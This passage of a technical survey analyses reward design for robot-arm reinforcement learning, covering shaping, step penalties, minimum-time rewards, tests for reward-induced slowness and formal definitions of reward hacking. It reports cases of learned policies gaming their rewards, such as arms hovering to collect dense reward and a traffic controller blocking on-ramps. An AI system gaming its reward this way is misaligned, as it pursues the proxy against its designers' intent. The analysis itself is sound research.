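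This scaling limits the total progress reward for an episode to 1, before discounting. An arm that hovers at a progress of 0.9 until time runs out earns about 0.9, less than any success. But if success ends the episode, an arm that hovers and finishes at the last moment earns about 1.9, while one that finishes early earns little more than 1. Fang and colleagues trained a robot with PPO on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and it succeeded at least as often as with a success reward alone. Success rates do not measure whether the robot became slower.

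On a real robot, Fang and colleagues combined the progress score with a penalty of 1 at every step before success. Each step spent waiting at a progress of 0.9 then has a reward of −0.1, so waiting never increases the total reward, but the net penalty is only a tenth of what it would be without the progress score. A longer route through states that look nearly finished can therefore have a higher total reward than a shorter one. For example, before discounting, ten steps at a progress of 0.9 total −1, while two steps at 0.2 total −1.6.

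With the progress score, the success rate rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Fang and colleagues tested each policy only ten times per task, so these gains are two and three extra successes and could easily be due to chance.

### What the theorem leaves to the learner

A program can have a reward that fits the theorem and still fail to find the optimal policy. PPO's advantage formula shows where shaping affects learning. If V(s) is the correct estimate of the return without shaping, the correct estimate with shaping is V(s) − Φ(s). With these estimates, the advantage of an action is

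r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) − (V(s) − Φ(s)) = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

and the potentials disappear. Shaping therefore makes a difference only while the critic is inaccurate. Early in training, when the critic might estimate zero everywhere, a movement that raises the potential from 20 to 21 has an advantage of about 0.9, even if the arm has never inserted the peg. As the critic improves, this guidance fades.

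Xu and colleagues use the term "potential collapse" for a problem with the same cancellation. Suppose an arm lifts an object and drops it at the last moment. The potential falls back to where it started, so the arm's total shaping reward is almost the same as if it had never touched the object. They argue that this makes it hard to credit partial success and makes training unstable.

They add a second potential for milestones. Their program divides the range of Φ into equal levels and records the highest level m that the arm has reached in the episode. The potential Ψ(m) rises with m and does not fall when the arm drops the object. The full reward is

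r = r_success + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·Ψ(m′) − Ψ(m)

Because the record m counts as part of the state, the theorem still applies, and Xu and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays the same.

However, the milestones cannot give the two arms permanently different totals without breaking the theorem's conditions. Starting from Ψ = 0, the milestone rewards over n steps add up to γⁿ·Ψ(m). In an open-ended task this shrinks to zero, so the arm that dropped the object ends up with the same total as the arm that never touched it. In an episode that ends, the difference remains only if the program does not reset the final potential to zero, and that can change the best policy. Milestones can safely change only the timing of the rewards. The arm receives the bonus as soon as it reaches a new level, then loses it gradually, at (1 − γ)·Ψ(m) per step. This may help while the critic is still inaccurate.

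Xu and colleagues tested the milestones separately on two simulated Meta-World tasks, pulling a lever and inserting a peg from the side. Training with ordinary potential-based shaping was unstable, and adding milestones made it faster and more stable. Both rewards have the same optimal policies in theory, so the difference came from how well the program could learn from each.

They also trained a real arm to insert a peg into a tight hole. After 20 minutes of training, it succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts with their full reward, 5 of 20 with a competing learned reward and none of 20 with a success reward alone. After an hour with the success reward alone, it succeeded in 8 of 20. This comparison shows how much a good progress measure can speed up learning, but it does not isolate the effect of the milestones.

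When a peg jams, the arm has to pull it partly out before trying again at a better angle, and the shaping reward is negative while it withdraws. Xu and colleagues count this as a limitation of their method, because the penalty discourages the right recovery. An optimal policy would still withdraw, because the arm regains the lost reward when it advances again. If withdrawing lowers the potential from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, the arm loses about 0.2 and then regains about 0.2. During training, however, the arm receives the penalty first, and if the critic is inaccurate, PPO may make withdrawal less likely before the arm has ever completed the recovery. The arm can then stay stuck at the hole even though pulling back and trying again would bring more total reward.

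## Rewards that favour finishing sooner

Potential-based shaping doesn't change how much the success reward favours finishing sooner. At Jia and Chen's discount factor, each step of delay reduces that reward by only half a percent. A designer who wants the arm to finish faster, or whose dense reward doesn't fit the theorem, has to make waiting less rewarding in some other way.

### Discounting more, or paying more for success

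Waiting yields a higher return than finishing when the dense reward per step, c, exceeds (1 − γ)·R, where R is the success reward. Lowering the discount factor γ raises this threshold but weakens the signal from distant successes. If hovering earned the MTBench average of 6.9 points per step, γ would have to fall to about 0.93 before a success reward of 100 outweighed it. At that γ, a success at step 130 would add less than 0.01 points to the return measured from the start of the episode.

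*Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning* (Jia and Chen, 2025), which preceded TSIL, does not rely on discounting to make robots fast, partly because the outcome is very sensitive to the exact discount factor.

A larger success reward also raises the threshold. The same paper uses 1,000 instead of 100, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 5 without changing the discount factor. But a large, rare reward makes returns vary more, so they are harder for the critic to estimate. Because the TSIL program rescales rewards by how much they vary, a larger success reward would also shrink the dense rewards once successes begin, weakening the guidance for an arm that still fails most of the time.

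### Charging for every step

A step penalty subtracts a fixed amount k at every step until the arm completes the task. A step of waiting then earns c − k, so delay pays only when

c > (1 − γ)·R + k

Jia and Chen included such a penalty among the methods they compared with TSIL. They set it to a tenth of the success reward divided by the horizon, which on Meta-World is 0.1 × 100/150, or about 0.067. They kept it small so that the total would not become excessive in long episodes. The penalty adds up to 10 points over 150 steps, but it raises the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.567.

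The table gives the returns of the three attempts at the peg for c = 1, under this penalty and some stronger changes. The returns include only rewards up to step 150.

| Change | Delay pays when c exceeds | Success at step 30 | Success at step 130 | Hovering to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 114.0 | 147.9 | 105.7 |
| Step penalty of 0.067 | 0.567 | 112.1 | 141.5 | 98.7 |
| Step penalty of 1 | 1.5 | 86.0 | 52.1 | 0 |
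| Discount factor of 0.98 | 2 | 77.3 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| Success reward of 1,000 | 5 | 888.3 | 617.0 | 105.7 |

With the small penalty, the slow success still leads the quick one by 29 points, compared with 34 without it.

A penalty and a larger success reward are closer than they look. Leaving out the dense rewards, an arm that succeeds after n steps has a return of

γⁿ·R − k·(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) = γⁿ·( R + k/(1 − γ) ) − k/(1 − γ)

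The last term is the same for every attempt, so it does not affect their ranking. A penalty of 0.067 therefore has the same effect on the ranking as raising the success reward from 100 to about 113. To outweigh a dense reward of 6.9 per step, the penalty would have to be 6.4, equivalent to a success reward of 1,380.

The equivalence no longer holds when failure can end an episode, because the arm can then escape the penalty by failing. In one task from Jia and Chen's earlier paper, pressing on the table with more than 20 newtons counts as a failure. Suppose this ends the episode, the arm loses 1 point per step after counting its dense rewards, and a proper attempt takes 50 steps. The attempt loses about 44 points in penalties and earns about 78 if it succeeds. Unless the arm succeeds more than 57% of the time, it scores higher on average by pressing too hard on the table at once. With a net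 penalty of 0.067 points per step, the break-even success rate is only about 4%.

An arm that stops early also gets no practice at the later stages of the task. This is one way a strong penalty could hinder exploration, a risk Jia and Chen mention when they argue that hand-set penalties need tuning for each task.

### Removing dense rewards during training

Dense rewards help most early in training, when the arm rarely succeeds, but do the most harm later, when it could finish but earns more by waiting. A dense-to-sparse schedule starts with dense rewards and removes them partway through training. Jia and Chen's version for Meta-World removes them at the halfway point, after 25 million steps. From then on, c is zero and any delay lowers the return.

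The idea comes from Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, who were trying to solve a different problem. Their simulated arm had to reach for or lift a block, and the program worked out the dense reward from a camera image. For reaching, the reward at each step was

1 − tanh(10·d)

where d is the distance to the block in metres, with a full point within 3 cm. The network that located the block was off by about 1.4 cm on average, so the dense reward was slightly wrong at almost every step. The sparse reward, a point for each step in which the arm touched the block, did not contain this error. Luo and colleagues started with the dense reward and switched to the sparse one after a set number of episodes.

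On the lifting task, the arm succeeded 99% of the time with the schedule, 65% with only dense rewards and 60% with only sparse rewards. Reaching was easier, and every method succeeded at least 95% of the time. When Luo and colleagues turned the camera by 10 degrees to make its estimates worse, the success rate fell to 33% with only sparse rewards but stayed at 100% with the schedule. These averages come from only three training runs per method, all in simulation.

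They are weak evidence about speed. The arm with the schedule collected about 175 points per reaching episode, at no more than 1 point per step, so it must have kept earning after it arrived. When the reward continues in the finished state, arriving early already earns more. A sparse reward doesn't always remove the incentive to wait, either. Luo and colleagues' sparse lifting reward gives 1.25 points per step for holding the block and 2.25 for having lifted it. If a lift ended the episode with a single reward of 2.25, the threshold would be 0.225 points per step at their discount factor of 0.9, and the arm would earn far more by holding the block forever.

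The timing of the switch matters too. If the arm has never succeeded by then, it loses its only guidance. An arm that has learned to hover beside the hole could still succeed with a random push, but its critic is now out of date. At c = 1 the critic would estimate the return from hovering at 200. Just after the switch, pushing the peg in has an advantage of 100 − 200 = −100, while waiting for one step has an advantage of 0.995 × 200 − 200 = −1. Until the critic adjusts, PPO would reduce the probability of the successful push far more than that of waiting. In their earlier paper, Jia and Chen changed the reward partway through training. They kept the policy but started again with a new critic, and at first trained only the critic.

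### The minimum-time reward

The simplest way to encourage speed is to drop the success reward and the dense rewards and keep only a penalty for each step. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this the minimum-time formulation. The robot receives −1 at every step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. Without discounting, reaching the goal at step 30 gives a return of −30, and reaching it at step 130 gives −130. Each extra step lowers the return by 1, however close the robot is to finishing.

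Under this definition, only reaching the goal can end an episode. If the robot runs out of time, Vasan and colleagues move it to a new starting position, keep the same goal and continue counting steps. They also add a penalty for the time a real robot would need to reset. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, a robot that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385. The robot gains nothing by failing quickly, and the designer can change the time limit without changing the task.

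Programs often discount this reward. The return for finishing after n steps is then −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which equals 200·γⁿ − 200 at γ = 0.995. So in an open-ended task, the discounted reward ranks policies the same way a single success reward of 200 would.

It also gives no more guidance than a success reward. Before the first success, every path earns −1 per step. Once the critic has learned this, its estimate is −200 everywhere and every action has an advantage of −1 − 0.995 × 200 + 200 = 0, so the arm can only reach its first success by accident.

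Vasan and colleagues found that the frequency of these accidents predicts whether training will work. For their real robots, they looked for a time limit at which the untrained policy reached the goal more than ten times in 20,000 steps. In episodes of 150 steps, that is about one success in 13 attempts. The untrained arm in the peg illustration would succeed once in 160,000 attempts. When the untrained policy reached the goal often enough, simulated arms trained this way learned more slowly than arms trained on dense rewards but ended up reaching their targets sooner.

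### Robots that learn from steps to success

A robot that can't reach a first success on its own can start by copying human demonstrations. This lets it complete the task some of the time, and a time-based reward can then make it faster.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, took this approach at the company Physical Intelligence. Their robots fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. People label each episode as a success or a failure, and the program turns the label into rewards:

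- 0 on the last step of a success
- −C on the last step of a failure, where C is a large constant
- −1 on every other step

Rewards are not discounted, so for successful episodes the critic learns to predict the number of steps left until success, as a negative number. Failed episodes have much lower values. The program divides these values by the length of the longest episode for each task, so that short and long tasks share one scale.

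The advantage then has a simple meaning. Before rescaling, and away from the end of an episode, the advantage over N steps is

A = (predicted steps left before) − (predicted steps left after) − N

For example, N = 50 covers one second at the robot's 50 commands per second. If the predicted number of steps left falls from 600 to 540 in that time, the robot has done 60 steps' worth of work in 50, and the advantage is +10. If the robot hovers, the prediction stays at 600 and the advantage is −50.

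Amin and colleagues use these advantages to label the training data rather than feeding them to PPO. Their method, RECAP, trains the policy to copy all the recorded movements, each with a text label for whether its advantage was above a cut-off for the task. At run time the robot always receives the positive label. Human operators can step in to correct mistakes, and the program labels every correction as positive. But Amin and colleagues say that even expert corrections cannot improve subtle qualities such as overall speed, and that the robot has to improve these through its own practice.

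Practice on the robot more than doubled throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, for making espresso and folding varied laundry. The comparison was with a model that had learned from demonstrations of the task but had not yet practised. Practice also roughly halved the failure rate. For espresso, the final success rate was above 90%, so the starting rate was probably around 80%. That improvement alone would raise throughput by only about an eighth. To double throughput, the average attempt must also have become shorter, taking a little over half as long as before.

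The effect of practice is easier to isolate in the T-shirt and shorts task, because the robots improved through two rounds without any human corrections. In each round, four robots made 300 attempts. Throughput rose by 50% overall, and in the second round the gain came mainly from speed, since the success rate was already above 90%. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second.

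None of these comparisons tests the time penalty separately, since practice also gave the robots more data. Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with two other learning methods on the T-shirt and shorts task, using the same robot data. One was a version of PPO. The other, which gives more weight to copying actions with higher advantages, reached a reasonable success rate but produced much slower policies, so a reward that favours speed did not guarantee a fast robot.

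Several 2026 systems reuse RECAP with small changes. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) sets the failure penalty to the maximum episode length. Every success then has a higher return than any failure, but failing at once can still have a higher expected return than a risky attempt. If the maximum is 600 steps and the robot has an even chance of success, carrying on has the higher expected return only if the attempt takes fewer than 300 more steps. In *WCM* (2026), operators take over failing attempts and turn them into successes, and the program puts a large negative reward at the point of failure. *ViVa* (2026) replaces RECAP's critic with one built on a video-generating model. Its robots succeeded in 80.0% of attempts at folding shirts, packing boxes and arranging paper rolls, compared with 63.3% with the usual kind of critic. These figures don't show whether the robots also became faster.

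Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, also predict the steps left, but they use the prediction as a dense reward. A model learns from demonstrations to estimate d, the number of steps to the goal. The robot's reward for each step is the fall in that estimate:

r = d(before) − d(after)

An episode ends when d becomes very small, so the same model also detects success. The discount factor can be as low as 0.9 because the robot earns reward for all progress and does not depend on a distant success reward.

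This reward is a plain difference in a potential equal to −d, so hovering can earn more than finishing only when finishing is risky, as with the plain differences that Tan and colleagues criticised. Ghasemipour and colleagues split the reward into a standard shaping term and a remainder of −(1 − γ)·d(after). The remainder penalises the robot more the further it is from the goal, as judged by how long the demonstrators would have taken to get there. Ghasemipour and colleagues say the result pushes the robot to be efficient and tends to keep it in states that the demonstrators handled well.

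The low discount factor makes that risk matter more. Suppose d is 5 beside the hole, and a failed push drops the peg and raises d to 50. The robot immediately loses 45 points. It can regain them by recovering, but at a discount factor of 0.9 those later points are worth only about 9. A successful push earns 5. Here, pushing is better than hovering only if it works more than about 88% of the time.

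In Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments, the reward raised the success rate of real robots pushing blocks across a table from about 62% to 87% after roughly 20 hours of practice, with one person looking after three or four robots. Their evidence on speed comes from a toy example in which a point has to travel to a target. The demonstrations detour through five waypoints, and a policy that copies them does the same. After training with the reward, the point takes a nearly direct route.

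### Telling the policy how much time remains

All these rewards push the robot towards one speed. In *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning*, Jia and Chen instead trained a policy that receives a schedule and adapts to it. They first had to find out how fast the robot could complete each task.

They began with an ordinary policy, trained on dense rewards and a success reward of 1,000. They then trained it further on a success reward multiplied by the time left on the clock:

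success reward = 1,000 × seconds remaining

With 5 seconds left, finishing earns 5,000 points. Finishing one step later, a twentieth of a second, earns 4,950, or about 4,925 after discounting. That single step of delay loses 1.5% of the reward, three times the loss from discounting alone. Jia and Chen did not train on this reward from the start, because an arm that has never succeeded would learn nothing from it.

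The resulting fast policy served as the teacher for a new one with two extra inputs, the remaining time and a time ratio between 0.2 and 1. The ratio sets how quickly the policy's internal clock runs down:

time left (next step) = time left − (length of one step) × ratio

At a ratio of 1 the policy has to finish in about the shortest feasible time, and at 0.5 it has twice as long. On real robots, the policy at a ratio of 1 placed a cube in a box in 3.25 seconds on average, compared with 6.24 for the ordinary policy. Pouring took 4.21 seconds instead of 6.34, and opening a drawer took 7.03 instead of 8.53. The faster policy also used different movements in the cube task. It slid the cube while grasping it and almost threw it into the box, while the ordinary policy approached, grasped, lifted and placed it in sequence. The faster policy had more training, so the reward may not account for the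 whole difference.

In this final stage, the reward favours finishing on schedule rather than as fast as possible. A success earns 1,000 points minus 100 for every second early or late, with no discounting. On its own, this reward led to policies that idled and then rushed, which is a sensible response to a deadline, much like waiting beside the hole until the last step. Jia and Chen therefore limited how fast objects could move, with a stricter limit when the schedule was looser. This encouraged policies that used spare time to handle objects carefully.

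The looser schedules helped when conditions differed from training. With twice the minimum time, the robot stacked one cube on another in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for the ordinary policy. It also poured 40 grains without spilling in 8 of 10 attempts, while the ordinary policy never did, although both policies had trained with a single grain. Splitting each of the ordinary policy's movements into three slowed it down, but the arm still knocked cubes out of place and spilled grains.

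## Slow because the reward favours it, or slow because learning fell short

A robot arm that takes 130 steps to finish a job that can be done in 30 may have learned the best policy for its reward, or training may have missed a better one. If finishing slowly earns more reward, further training will not speed the arm up and may slow it down. A new reward may change nothing if finishing quickly already earns more, because the problem is then in how the program learns.

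### Scoring a known fast episode

Comparing two returns under the training reward can show whether the reward or the learning made a robot slow. One return is from an episode in which the robot completed the task quickly, and the other is from its usual slow behaviour, starting from the same position. The reward is at fault if the slow behaviour has the higher return, and learning fell short if the fast episode does.

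The fast episode can come from a human operator, a policy trained on a different reward, or a lucky attempt in the robot's own training. Both scores should use the discount factor, ending rule and time-limit treatment from training. In the peg example with a dense reward of 1 per step, a quick success outscores hovering if nothing counts after step 150, so an arm that hovers has failed to learn. If the program adds an estimate of later reward at the cut-off, hovering scores higher, so the reward is the problem. Measuring that later reward by letting the arm keep running past the cut-off is safer than relying on the critic's estimate, which may be wrong.

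It is easier to tell why the arm is slow with the minimum-time reward, because that reward always favours finishing sooner. If the arm can reliably finish at step 30 but takes 130 steps, the reward cannot be the reason.

A low score for one fast episode is weaker evidence about whether the reward favours slowness than a high score would be, because another fast episode might pass through states with higher dense rewards and outscore the slow behaviour. A designer should score several fast episodes before changing the reward.

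Jia and Chen collected some of the data this test needs. They grouped training episodes by completion time and discounted dense return, then measured how much of PPO's total positive advantage came from each group. But their dense return leaves out the success reward, so it cannot show which episodes had the higher total return. Their measure of "reward-distracted" learning multiplies each episode's positive advantage by its normalised completion time and by its dense return on a scale from 0 to 1. If an episode succeeds at step 130 with the highest dense return, 87% of its positive advantage therefore counts as reward-distracted, even if a quick success would have earned a higher total return. An action can also have a positive advantage in an episode with a poor return.

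### When haste drops the object

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a glass to a shelf, and its only reward is 100 for success, discounted by a factor of 0.995 per step. Success at step 30 scores 86.0, and success at step 130 scores 52.1. But if hurrying drops the glass half the time and careful carrying never does, hurrying scores only 43.0 on average, and the reward favours the slower arm. One fast episode is therefore not enough to show that a slow arm has failed to learn.

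A test of whether the reward favours slowness has to score the fast behaviour over many attempts, including the failures. This also applies to the plain progress rewards that Tan and colleagues criticised. Under those rewards, a policy of risky pushes may not outscore hovering on average, even though a single successful push does.

In the glass example, the slow behaviour scores higher and nothing is wrong with the reward. Scoring slow behaviour higher is a fault only if the designer would have preferred the fast behaviour even with its failures.

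The reward could also favour too much haste. If hurrying succeeded 70% of the time, it would score 60.2, more than careful carrying, even though the arm would drop three glasses in ten. An arm that stayed careful under this reward would be slow because learning fell short, but its owner might prefer it. A penalty of more than about 31 points per dropped glass would make careful carrying score higher again.

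*Z-1* (2026), a method for training vision-language-action models, guards against this kind of haste. It gives earlier successes higher scores and compares attempts in groups. When every attempt in a group succeeds, it subtracts the group's lowest score from each score, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give advantages of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Subtracting the average would give the slowest success an advantage of −0.1, and training would push the policy away from an attempt that worked. According to *Z-1*, treating slower successes as negative examples can overemphasise short attempts at the expense of reliable completion.

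### Three reward designs for the same arm

The main controlled comparison comes from Vasan and colleagues, who trained Reacher, a simulated two-link arm that moves in a plane. The arm should get its fingertip to a target quickly and keep it there. The policy receives the fingertip's position and velocity and the direction and distance to the target, and it outputs a torque for each of the two joints. Reacher-Easy and Reacher-Hard differ in target size.

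Vasan and colleagues compared three designs:

| Design | Reward at each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 inside the target, minus the distance to it elsewhere | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, 0 elsewhere | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target and almost still |

Every arm was trained with SAC, using the same settings and a discount factor of 0.99, and each training run was repeated 30 times. Arms with the dense reward learned fastest, followed by those with the contact reward. Minimum-time training was slower and varied more between runs.

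The ranking changed after training. Vasan and colleagues tested each final policy on 500 episodes of 5,000 steps. The minimum-time policies reached the target about three times faster on Reacher-Easy and about twice as fast on Reacher-Hard. They also spent more time inside it, which earned them over 500 extra points per episode at 1 point per step.

These averages may mix speed with reliability. If an episode where the arm never reaches the target counts as 5,000 steps, failing in 2% of episodes adds 100 steps to the average. An arm that is usually fast but sometimes fails could then look much slower than it usually is.

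Vasan and colleagues also scored the policies on each other's rewards, which is close to the test above. On the dense reward, the minimum-time policies roughly matched the dense-trained ones on Reacher-Easy and beat them on Reacher-Hard. The Reacher-Hard result points to a failure of learning, because the dense-trained policies scored lower on their own reward than policies trained without it.

The near tie on Reacher-Easy is less decisive, but the reward formula helps to interpret it. Every step outside the target earns zero or less and every step inside earns 1, so an arm that arrives sooner and stays always scores more. If one arm arrives at step 20 and another at step 60, their undiscounted totals over 1,000 steps are 980 and 940, leaving out the distance penalties, a gap of only 4%. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, their returns are about 82 and 55. SAC's training therefore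 favoured early arrival much more strongly than the totals suggest. SAC also adds a bonus for varied actions, which these scores leave out, so they don't exactly match its training objective.

The contact reward also favours arriving early and staying, yet the arms trained on it scored lower on that reward than the minimum-time arms did. They did about as well as the dense-trained arms, or slightly better. Replacing the dense reward with the sparse contact reward therefore made little difference while episodes still lasted 1,000 steps. The large improvement came with the minimum-time design, which also changed when episodes ended.

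### Episode rules as another explanation

Once an arm has learned to reach its target, it spends most of a fixed 1,000-step episode holding still there, and it gets only one new target per episode. A minimum-time arm that arrives in 50 steps gets about 20 new targets in the same period, so its replay buffer contains many more reaching movements. This extra practice could explain much of the difference in speed, whatever the reward.

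The minimum-time arm also has to stop before its episode can end. Arms trained with the other two designs scored poorly on the minimum-time measure, and Vasan and colleagues say these arms struggled to reach near-zero velocity. Those two designs give an arm the same point for moving inside the target as for resting there. In *AnyBody* (2025), a set of manipulation tasks for robots with different bodies, the reaching task has a fixed length because an arm is often still moving when it reaches the goal. The pushing task, where success is easier to detect, ends as soon as the object crosses the goal line.

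An experiment would have to train each reward both with and without ending the episode at the target to separate the effect of the reward from that of the episode rule. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, at least makes this rule a separate choice from the reward formula. One of its rewards is twice the robot's reach minus the distance to the target, with no bonus for arriving. Because this reward is nearly always positive, it favours early arrival if the episode continues afterwards, but hovering just outside the target if arrival ends the episode. The reward would therefore explain a slow arm only if arrival ends the episode.

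No direct replication of the Reacher comparison seems to have appeared. The closest later experiment is in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a program to turn a crystal to a target orientation. The paper compares a dense reward with a reward of −1 per step, and both versions add 100 for reaching the target. Over five training runs, the −1 reward slowed learning but led to the same final performance. That result would fit the view that episode rules mattered in Vasan and colleagues' results, but the task is very different, and the dense reward already shrank as the episode went on.

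*AtomicRL* (2026) found that on long simulated manipulation tasks, robots trained with a learning algorithm called SAPO succeeded more often when rewarded for completing subtasks than when given denser rewards for progress within them. It suggests that dense rewards may dilute the signal from final success as the policy improves, so it reduces them gradually during training. The comparison covers success rates, not completion times, so it can't show whether either reward made the robots slow.

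### Smaller differences on real arms

Vasan and colleagues repeated the comparison on two real robot arms that learned from camera images, a UR5 reaching for a red target on a screen and a Franka reaching for a bean bag on a table. They tested the UR5 policies on 2,500 episodes of 500 steps and the Franka policies on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The minimum-time policies were only slightly faster than the policies trained on dense rewards, though they again stayed on target longer.

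The rewards may explain part of even this small gap. In minimum-time training, the UR5's episode ended when the target filled more than 1.5% of the image, and the Franka's ended when the bean bag filled more than 12%. The dense reward was 800 times the share of the image that the target filled, with less weight towards the edges and a maximum of 4. A target at the centre earns this maximum when it fills only 0.5% of the image, which is below both thresholds.

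An arm can therefore earn the full dense reward from further away than the minimum-time rule allows. If Vasan and colleagues used the same thresholds to decide when an arm had arrived, the dense-trained arms gained nothing by closing the remaining distance. A fast episode and a slow one could then score the same, which would explain the delay. Scoring the real arms' policies on the dense reward would help settle this, as it did in simulation.

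### Which cases count as reward hacking

DeepMind researchers use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended result. Reward hacking is a closely related term from reinforcement learning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally in terms of a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy reward, which the program optimises.

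The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward ranks them the other way round. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

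This is a strict standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may choose actions at random in any proportions, any two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable unless one gives every policy the same score. Potential-based shaping meets the standard when the program handles episode endings correctly, because it then leaves the ranking unchanged. Most other dense rewards fail, including those that work well in practice.

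Vasan and colleagues' dense reward is also hackable. It gives a higher score to an arm that reaches the target at step 150 and stays than to one that arrives at step 100 and then leaves, while a true reward that counts only arrival time ranks them the other way. But this reversal does not explain why the dense-trained arms were slow on Reacher-Hard, where the faster policies scored higher on both measures. Hackability is a property of a pair of rewards and does not show what a particular robot learned. To tell whether the reward favours a robot's slowness, the test checks for the same kind of reversal between the robot's slow behaviour and a fast behaviour it could have.

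Whether slow behaviour counts as hacking also depends on the true reward. An arm that hovers because hovering scores more than succeeding is clearly hacking. An arm that always succeeds, but late, is hacking only if the true reward includes speed. The arm that carries the glass slowly to avoid dropping it is not hacking, since the designer also prefers this.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a definition of reward hacking based on the result of optimisation. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, as well as mediocre policies that do no worse than the base policy.

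Under this definition, whether a slow arm counts as reward hacking can depend on the base policy. Suppose the true reward is the discounted success reward, the training reward correlates with it, and training produces an arm that always inserts the peg at step 130, for a true return of 52.1. A base policy that succeeds at step 30 in half its attempts and otherwise fails has a true return of 43.0, so the slow arm is an improvement and does not count as hacking. If the base policy instead succeeds at step 30 in 80% of its attempts, its true return is 68.8 and the same slow arm does count. An arm that never inserts the peg has a true return of zero, so it counts as hacking with either base policy.

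Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic experiment also shows how to rule out a failure of learning. A program controlled a few cars among human drivers. The proxy reward was average speed, and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. Trained on the proxy, the program learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving while other drivers waited. The true reward fell from −2,280 for the base policy to −57,380. Training on the true reward reached −930, so the learning method could find good behaviour when the reward favoured it.

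If a robot is slow even though its reward favours speed, learning fell short, because a perfect learner with the same reward would have made it faster. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking in terms of the policy that is optimal for the proxy. Under that version, a robot's failure to learn the optimal policy cannot make its reward hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues' own wording is looser. If "optimised" includes any policy that training produces, a badly trained robot could perform worse than the base policy and appear to be hacking its reward.

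Poor learning can also hide a bad reward. If an arm inserts the peg promptly when hovering would earn more reward, it has not yet found the behaviour its reward favours. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are not optimal, and that better optimisation can change behaviour suddenly. They cite a simulated running robot that discovered a cartwheel scoring so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. Fixing a learning problem can therefore make a robot slower if its reward favours delay, so it is worth calculating the total reward for hovering as well as for fast insertion.

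When the test points to learning, the source of the fast episode helps narrow down the cause. If it came from a human operator or another policy, the robot may never have found a fast solution. If it came from the robot's own training, the robot found a fast solution but failed to retain it.

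## How training loses a fast solution it has found

If an arm inserts the peg at step 30 and this earns more reward than anything else it does, PPO makes the moves in that episode slightly more likely. The arm keeps the fast solution only if that solution comes up often enough in later episodes for PPO to build on this small gain before other updates cancel it.

### The weak pull towards a rare behaviour

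Consider a policy that chooses between two behaviours, a fast success with probability p and a slow one with probability 1 − p. Networks usually make such a choice with a softmax, which gives each behaviour a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

p = exp(z₁) / ( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) )

Jia and Chen's MiniGrid policy picks each of its moves this way. If the fast success has a return L points higher than the slow one, the expected push on its score, before any clipping, is

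p · (1 − p) · L

With a lead of 10 points, the push is 2.5 when the policy uses both behaviours equally often, but only 0.099 when it uses the fast one in 1% of episodes. The push is so small in the second case because fast episodes are rare. Each one still has a large advantage, 9.9 points, because an accurate critic expects a return only 0.1 above that of a slow success.

p therefore grows most slowly at the start. With plain updates of a fixed step size, raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about seven times as long as raising it from 0.1 to 0.5. PPO's clipping slows growth further because it usually limits each update to multiplying p by 1.2, which raises it only from 0.01 to 0.012 in the first update. At that rate, p takes 22 updates to reach 0.5, and each must include the fast success.

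The fast success can even lose probability while the arm is still learning to avoid failure. The table shows a policy with three possible outcomes. Each behaviour's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to study the training of language models.

| | Fast success | Slow success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
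| Return | 110 | 100 | 0 |
| Probability | 1% | 80% | 19% |
| Advantage | 28.9 | 18.9 | −81.1 |
| Push on the score | 0.29 | 15.1 | −15.4 |

The fast success has the highest advantage and its score rises, yet its probability falls. Under a softmax, a behaviour becomes more likely only if its score rises faster than the average score, weighted by how often the policy uses each behaviour. Here that average rises by 9.2, while the fast success's score rises by only 0.29. Its probability falls even with perfect advantages and unlimited data. Once failures have nearly disappeared, the fast success starts to become more likely again, but it starts from a lower probability and gets only small updates, as in the two-behaviour case.

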